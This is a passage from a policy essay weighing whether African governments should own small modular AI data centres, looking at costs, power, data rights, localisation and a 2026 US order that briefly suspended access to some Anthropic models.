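Kallot proposes to deal with unreliable power by building small and choosing sites carefully. Stanislav Kazanov, a data engineer quoted by allAfrica, makes the argument more fully, saying that modular data centres can stand next to a geothermal or solar plant "instead of waiting for a 10-year grid upgrade". Companies in richer countries are already doing something similar. In England, Carbon3.ai is putting five modular units on a landfill site and running them on its gas (Computer Weekly's *First HPE datacentre modules set to land at Derbyshire AI site*).

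This works best at the low end of Amini's range. Solar panels in a sunny country produce about a fifth of their rated power on average, so a 100-kilowatt Pod running day and night on solar alone needs roughly 500 kilowatts of panels, plus batteries that hold about 1.4 megawatt-hours for the night. A large school or hospital could install that. A 25-megawatt site would need 250 times as much, or a steady source like geothermal, which most countries don't have. It would also be a large load on a small grid. In Rwanda, which has about 406 megawatts of generation, one such site would use 6% of the total.

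Cost is a harder problem for her. Small sites spread the cost of engineers, spare parts and security over fewer chips, and a government buying 40 GPUs has little bargaining power with NVIDIA. Kallot replied in Geneva that countries need "the right infrastructure in the right hands", and at the summit she called the new equipment "affordable", but she gave no price. Factory-built modules should save some construction costs, and buying through Foxconn may lower hardware costs.

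Whether owning GPUs is cheaper than renting them depends mostly on how much they are used. Suppose a 40-GPU Pod costs $4 million over four years, with $1.6 million for the GPUs and the rest for servers, housing, electricity and staff. The total is a guess for illustration. Sarah Rees, whose company Signwl tracks GPU prices, told allAfrica that renting an H100 in May 2026 cost an average of $7.32 an hour worldwide and $13.55 in Africa. At the world price, the Pod would be cheaper than renting if its GPUs were in use more than 39% of the time. That threshold falls to 21% at the African price and rises to 78% if a provider charges half the world average.

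Expensive energy can't explain much of the African price difference, although Rees blames it along with limited supply. Even at a high rate of 30 cents a kilowatt-hour, a GPU that needs 2.5 kilowatts uses 75 cents of electricity an hour, and the price difference is more than $6. Scarcity, expensive financing and weak competition are more likely causes. If so, new African capacity from either Amini or Cassava could bring prices down.

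All of this assumes there is enough work for the machines. Tsado and Miller warn that new data centres "risk sitting empty" without affordable GPUs, useful datasets and organised demand. Their estimate of Africa's unmet demand for training is equivalent to about 270 GPUs running continuously, which seven of Amini's smallest Pods could supply. Inference would add to that demand, perhaps a great deal, but a 25-megawatt site would need enough work for 10,000 GPUs.

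Kallot has a reasonable answer to this at small scale. A government that digitises its records creates work for its own Pod, and it can add modules when the first one fills up. Tsado and Miller also want governments to be the first big customers, and they mention Amini favourably as a company that makes data usable. One of their examples also fits her plan. InstaDeep, a Tunisian AI company, bought a single ready-built NVIDIA system in 2018 and later reached a valuation of $680 million. Tunisia's leading incubator then shared a similar machine among eight startups. InstaDeep might have succeeded with rented GPUs, so the example doesn't prove that ownership mattered, but it does show that a small machine can be useful when capable people are waiting to use it.

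But they expect a market like this to take five to seven years to develop, and GPUs lose much of their value in that time. A government that buys 40 GPUs too early wastes a few million dollars, while buying 10,000 could waste hundreds of millions, so it makes sense to fill the first Pod before ordering more.

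## Whether owning infrastructure reduces dependence on foreign AI

Kallot's case for local data centres depends on the claim that a country that owns its infrastructure will rely less on foreign AI. Dependence here means that foreign owners can set the price, terms and availability of the AI a country uses. Ownership reduces this dependence for services already running and for the records they use. It does much less to secure future supplies of chips, and by itself it won't change which languages AI models handle well or who labels the data.

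### From compute to dependence

Kallot has made parts of this argument in several talks and a commentary. It starts from the claim that people without compute can't build AI. At the Nairobi summit in May 2026, according to FindTube's captions, she said Africa's small share of compute left developers in Kampala, Nairobi and Bangui "stuck at the bottom of the AI value chain". They then have to use systems that other people built. In her Geneva keynote, according to Digital Watch's transcript, she said these systems don't represent "our culture, our languages", and that AI could erase centuries of local knowledge.

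Kallot says computer science graduates from Kenya to the Philippines work as data labellers, tagging images or rating answers so that a model can learn from them. The data also goes abroad. "Africa has always been the source, never the refinery," she said at an MIT Solve event in September 2026, as SDGCounting and Kickert report. In the 2025 commentary that Gavi republished, she writes that richer countries keep control of the industry and its profits. She concludes that poorer countries should own the infrastructure.

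The commentary describes the tech industry as "fundamentally extractive," like colonial economies. Many others make the same comparison. Salami, a technology consultant in Lagos, defines digital colonialism partly by foreign ownership of Africa's digital infrastructure, which fits Kallot's remedy. The journalist Karen Hao, interviewed by the AI Now Institute, also compares AI companies to empires, but she recommends small models that communities control. Her main example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station that built a speech recognition tool from its own archive and kept control by refusing to give the recordings to big technology companies. Hao doesn't say who owned the computers. So someone can accept the colonial comparison without concluding that governments should buy GPUs.

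The comparison also fits data less well than minerals. A country that shares a copy of its land records still has them, whereas it no longer has the copper it exports. It does lose income, privacy and control over how others use the copy. Those losses can be serious, but they don't prevent local developers from training on the same data.

### Building on rented machines and borrowed models

Developers need compute to build AI, but they can rent it. Suppose a team in Uganda wants to fine-tune an open-weight model with two billion parameters on 100 million tokens of local text. This would take 6 × (2 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one NVIDIA H100 could finish in about 50 minutes. At the average African rental price of $13.55 an hour, the run would cost about $11. A real project would need many trial runs, but a hundred would cost about $1,100.

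Training a model of that size from scratch on a trillion tokens would take about 8,300 GPU-hours and cost roughly $61,000 at the average world price. That is more than most students and many startups can afford, but far less than the cost of a data centre.

Kallot's own examples support this. Her commentary names two local models, Amini's Earth Foundation Model and Lelapa AI's Vulavula. Amini released its model before announcing any data centre, so it presumably trained the model on other people's machines. Schoemaker's *The Off-Switch Problem* lists more African projects, including Masakhane's open language tools and models that Sunbird AI has adapted in Uganda. These projects succeeded, though, and nobody knows how many developers gave up because they couldn't pay for compute. Duke University's account of a discussion on sharing compute adds that researchers without affordable compute can't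 test or audit other people's AI either.

Open-weight models reduce a different kind of dependence, because a developer can't remotely switch off a model whose weights a government has already downloaded. SAIIA reports that Malaysia built its national AI programme on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that Singapore chose Alibaba's Qwen over Meta's Llama. But it points out that Chinese companies have begun to hold back their best systems, that a model carries the assumptions of the place where it was trained, and that it still needs chips to run on. A country that relies on open weights also depends on foreign companies continuing to release good models.

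Renting GPUs creates a more lasting dependence for inference than for training. A developer who rents them for a week to train a model can download the weights, and the provider then has no control over them, while a ministry that rents GPUs to answer citizens' questions needs them every day. The argument for ownership is therefore strongest for inference, especially where the work is steady and the records are sensitive. Kallot proposes using small data centres mostly for this kind of work.

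### Languages, labelling and unpaid data

Local compute doesn't make a model good at local languages. The Ugandan team could afford the training run, but 100 million tokens is about the length of a thousand books, and many African languages have much less digital text than that. To produce more, people have to record speech, scan documents and check the results. Nigeria's N-ATLAS project prioritises this work, according to TechCabal Insights. Egypt has trained a model called Karnak on Arabic data and uses it across government, including as a legal assistant for citizens. Kallot's document-reading product addresses the shortage of text more directly than her data centres do.

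The effect on data labelling is even more doubtful. Labelling companies employ many people because foreign customers want cheap labour, and installing GPUs in Nairobi doesn't change that demand. A small data centre needs only a few engineers. Cheaper compute could help indirectly by letting local companies grow and hire developers, but those companies would also need capital and customers. There is little evidence on whether this happens.

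Governments may not want the outsourcing work to go away, either. Right after Kallot complained at the summit that Africans were "paid to label data and not empowered to build", Kenya's President Ruto praised the outsourcing companies that had come to Kenya, including Teleperformance, which he called the largest in the world. Outsourcing covers much more than labelling, and a president would welcome the jobs. Data & Society's *Toward Self-Determined AI Development in Africa* describes the working conditions of people who annotate content for AI as inhumane. Labour law and better contracts could address those conditions sooner than a data centre could.

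Building local AI also creates labelling work. People who correct a machine's reading of old title deeds do much the same job as people who label data for an American company, but their own government can keep the results. Kallot's complaint may be most defensible as a complaint about who keeps the results.

Data rights matter more than servers in determining who keeps the results. Tech Policy Press' *How Digital Colonialism Threatens Kenya's Silicon Savannah* describes how hundreds of thousands of Kenyan farmers supply data to platforms such as DigiFarm and KAOP. Insurers, lenders and others can use the data, and farmers may then have to pay for the resulting advice. The Kenyan telecoms company Safaricom runs DigiFarm and a Kenyan state research body runs KAOP, although the article attributes this problem to foreign control. Moving the platforms' servers to Nairobi would not give farmers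 new rights over their data.

In Geneva, Kallot said Amini was helping spice farmers in Nepal build their own datasets and profit from them. If the farmers' contracts guarantee them payment or a veto, the arrangement would answer the objection better than a data centre would, but she did not give the terms.

### Starting with problems and sharing the machines

*An African Perspective for Building AI for Global South*, a Carnegie India podcast (Singh and Ononiwu, 2026), sets out the main alternative to national ownership. Raymond Ononiwu runs Horus Labs, which is building AI infrastructure in Rwanda, so he has a commercial interest of his own. He compares training to inventing an engine and inference to running a transport system, and says most countries need the transport system. He calls rebuilding Amazon's cloud at home "almost a fool's errand". He says a government should first choose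 a problem in health, farming or education, then ask whether AI is the right tool, and only then decide what hardware it needs.

He would have countries share as much as possible. They would build regional data centres where electricity is cheapest and divide the cost. They would also sign agreements for "data embassies", sites where the host country agrees to treat a guest's data as subject to the guest's own law. Developers could train models on Amazon's machines, then run the finished models in their own countries. States would negotiate for GPUs on behalf of several private operators, because an order for 1,000 gets better terms than an order for 100. For the public, he suggests the AI equivalent of a toll-free number, with 100 or 200 free minutes of speech recognition that would work on even the simplest phone.

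The best argument for this plan is that a ministry can rent compute until it knows how much it needs, instead of paying for idle GPUs. India has tried shared access, with a public pool of more than 34,000 GPUs for startups, researchers and public bodies, according to the World Economic Forum's *How the Global South is reimagining the future of AI* (2026).

Ononiwu and Kallot both favour small models, renewable power and cooperation between countries. Ononiwu also wants a country's data and compute to be under its own law. They disagree mainly about whether each government should own a site. Data embassies would let a country use a neighbour's machines without giving up legal control of its records, which would remove one of the best reasons for owning a site. But this arrangement needs a treaty and a neighbour that keeps to it, and a small state might reasonably prefer to keep its most sensitive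 records at home.

### What data localisation costs

Some governments try to reduce dependence by requiring companies to keep data in the country, a policy called data localisation. TechCabal Insights reports that Nigeria can designate data as having "strategic economic importance" and require sensitive categories to stay onshore, and that Kenya requires a local copy of all personal data. Where local infrastructure is poor, such rules raise costs for everyone. They can also favour multinationals, which already have compliance staff, over the local startups that governments want to help.

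A data-localization rule costs a company less if it only requires a local copy, because the company can store the data in Nairobi and still process it on cheaper GPUs elsewhere. If the rule bans sending the data abroad, the company has to use local GPUs. At average prices for May 2026, 1,000 GPU-hours a month would cost a startup $13,550 in Africa instead of $7,320. A large bank could afford the extra $6,230, but that expense might put a company with five employees out of business.

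In her commentary, Kallot asks governments to favour local computing power. This could mean moving government work to local machines or requiring private companies to move theirs. The first option gives a new data centre a customer at public expense, while the second makes startups pay and would also bring business to companies like Amini. Strict rules for only health, tax and identity records would protect the most important data at a much lower cost than rules for all data.

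TechCabal Insights says that Africa gives up leverage without sovereign compute, and that reliable power has to come first. It therefore objects mainly to imposing localisation before affordable local capacity exists, and this objection would be much weaker if African GPU prices fell to the world average.

### Imported chips and five kinds of control

The hardest objection to Kallot's plan is that a "sovereign" data centre is full of foreign equipment. SAIIA cites a Stanford survey of commercial sovereignty products, which found that most only rearrange dependence, because the chips and expertise still come from abroad. It adds that Cassava's GPU site runs on NVIDIA hardware and that NVIDIA owns shares in Cassava. Amini's data centres rely on the Taiwanese company Foxconn and the French company Bull. Schoemaker argues that constructing such buildings does not in itself provide agency.

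Whether the objection succeeds depends on which of five kinds of control is at stake: location (where the machines are), ownership (who can sell them or decide who uses them), operation (who runs the hardware and software day to day), legal jurisdiction (whose courts and officials can demand data or stop a service), or supply (where chips, spare parts and upgrades come from).

| Control | Foreign cloud, servers abroad | Foreign cloud, local servers | Shared regional site | Government-owned Pod |
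|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Abroad | Local | Neighbouring country | Local |
| Ownership | Foreign | Foreign | Shared | Local |
| Operation | Foreign | Mostly foreign | Regional | Local, with Amini's help |
| Legal jurisdiction | Foreign | Local and foreign | Host's, unless a treaty changes it | Mostly local |
| Supply | Foreign | Foreign | Foreign | Foreign |

Kallot's model clearly changes where the infrastructure is located. It also changes who owns it if the government pays for the equipment, but under the Barbados plan the government might own only a third of the finished site.

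Owning infrastructure makes an important difference to jurisdiction. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can require companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, 2026) reports that a guide grading seven large cloud providers found none with a solution to this. Data held in an American company's data centre in Cape Town is therefore still within reach of American law. Data on a machine that a government owns and runs itself is mostly out of reach, as long as no supplier under US jurisdiction has access to it.

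Barbados's control over operation is less certain, because Amini supplies the software as well as the hardware. For Barbados, Amini is itself a small foreign company. If it failed or raised its prices, the government would need people who could run the system without it. Schoemaker argues that a domestic product that is as hard to leave as a foreign one has only "changed the flag" on the dependence. He wants governments to insist on open standards and exit rights, and a buyer of Amini's seven layers should ask to be able to replace each one separately.

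Owning infrastructure hardly reduces dependence on foreign suppliers. Nothing in the deal provides for African chips, although TechTrends KE reports that Bull's Alexandre Jouys spoke of "supply chain independence" when the partnership was announced. Making chips locally wouldn't be enough to end this dependence either. TechCabal Insights describes a Kenyan chipmaker, Semiconductor Technologies Limited, that relied on American grants, discounted materials and customers. It lost that support when the US administration changed and is now struggling to survive.

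Still, a supplier can harm a government that rents computing power faster than one that owns it. A cloud company can end a service the same day, whereas installed chips keep running if their maker stops selling to the country. If one in ten failed each year and nobody could replace them, a 40-GPU Pod would still have about 26 working GPUs after four years. The government would fall behind and might lose software updates, but it would have time to find another supplier. So although owning a data centre doesn't make a country independent, it doesn't follow that owning is as risky as renting.

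Kallot doesn't claim that countries can do without foreign technology. "We have to embrace global innovation," she said in Geneva, adding that countries should reject AI products that don't serve their purposes. When she announced the partnership, she said the question was whether the infrastructure would be "held with us, or for us". This is a reasonable standard, close to SAIIA's definition of sovereignty as the ability to choose one's dependencies. But it is a weaker aim than to "own and operate our own infrastructure", as she put it at the summit. A Cassava site with African shareholders or a well-designed regional data centre might also meet the weaker standard.

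### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 12, 2026, the US government, citing national security, ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disagreed with the decision and said it believed the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the order on June 30, and access returned the next day.

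Users in Africa lost access to Fable 5, as did Americans. *America Switched Off My AI* (2026) was written by a paying customer in South Africa who had used the model earlier that week and opened it on June 13 to find "Model isn't available." As the Atlantic Council says, the order wasn't aimed at Africa, and African governments learned of it from the news.

Schoemaker describes a fraud-detection team, a farming startup and a public helpline that lost access overnight, but he does not name them. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. Most users probably only had to use a less capable model for two and a half weeks.

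Local hardware would not have preserved access to Fable or Mythos, because Anthropic doesn't publish their weights and customers had no copy to run. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic also needed a licence to export or transfer the models themselves, so it couldn't legally have installed them in a Kenyan data centre without American permission. Renting servers in another country didn't preserve access either. Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

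Software that can switch to another model is the cheapest protection against an order like this. *Open platforms beat power plays* treats the episode as a reason not to build on a single company's proprietary model. Vota (2026), in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa’s Artificial Intelligence Floor*, argues for using the best foreign models while building a local base that doesn't depend on them. A government can take either precaution without owning GPUs.

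Ownership would matter if a foreign government stopped its companies from renting any compute to a country. Downloaded weights would then be of little use without a machine to run them on, but a ministry with its own Pod could still run them. The June order was much narrower, but Mayer Brown calls the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented, so a broader order is now easier to imagine.

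A government can treat the extra cost of ownership as insurance. The illustrative Pod costs $4 million over four years. If its GPUs are in use only 20% of the time, renting the same GPU-hours at the average world price would cost about $2 million, so the government would pay roughly $500,000 extra a year for protection and legal control. That could be worthwhile for a hospital system or a tax office that can't stop working. It would be hard to justify for a general-purpose chatbot, since citizens could manage without it for a few weeks.
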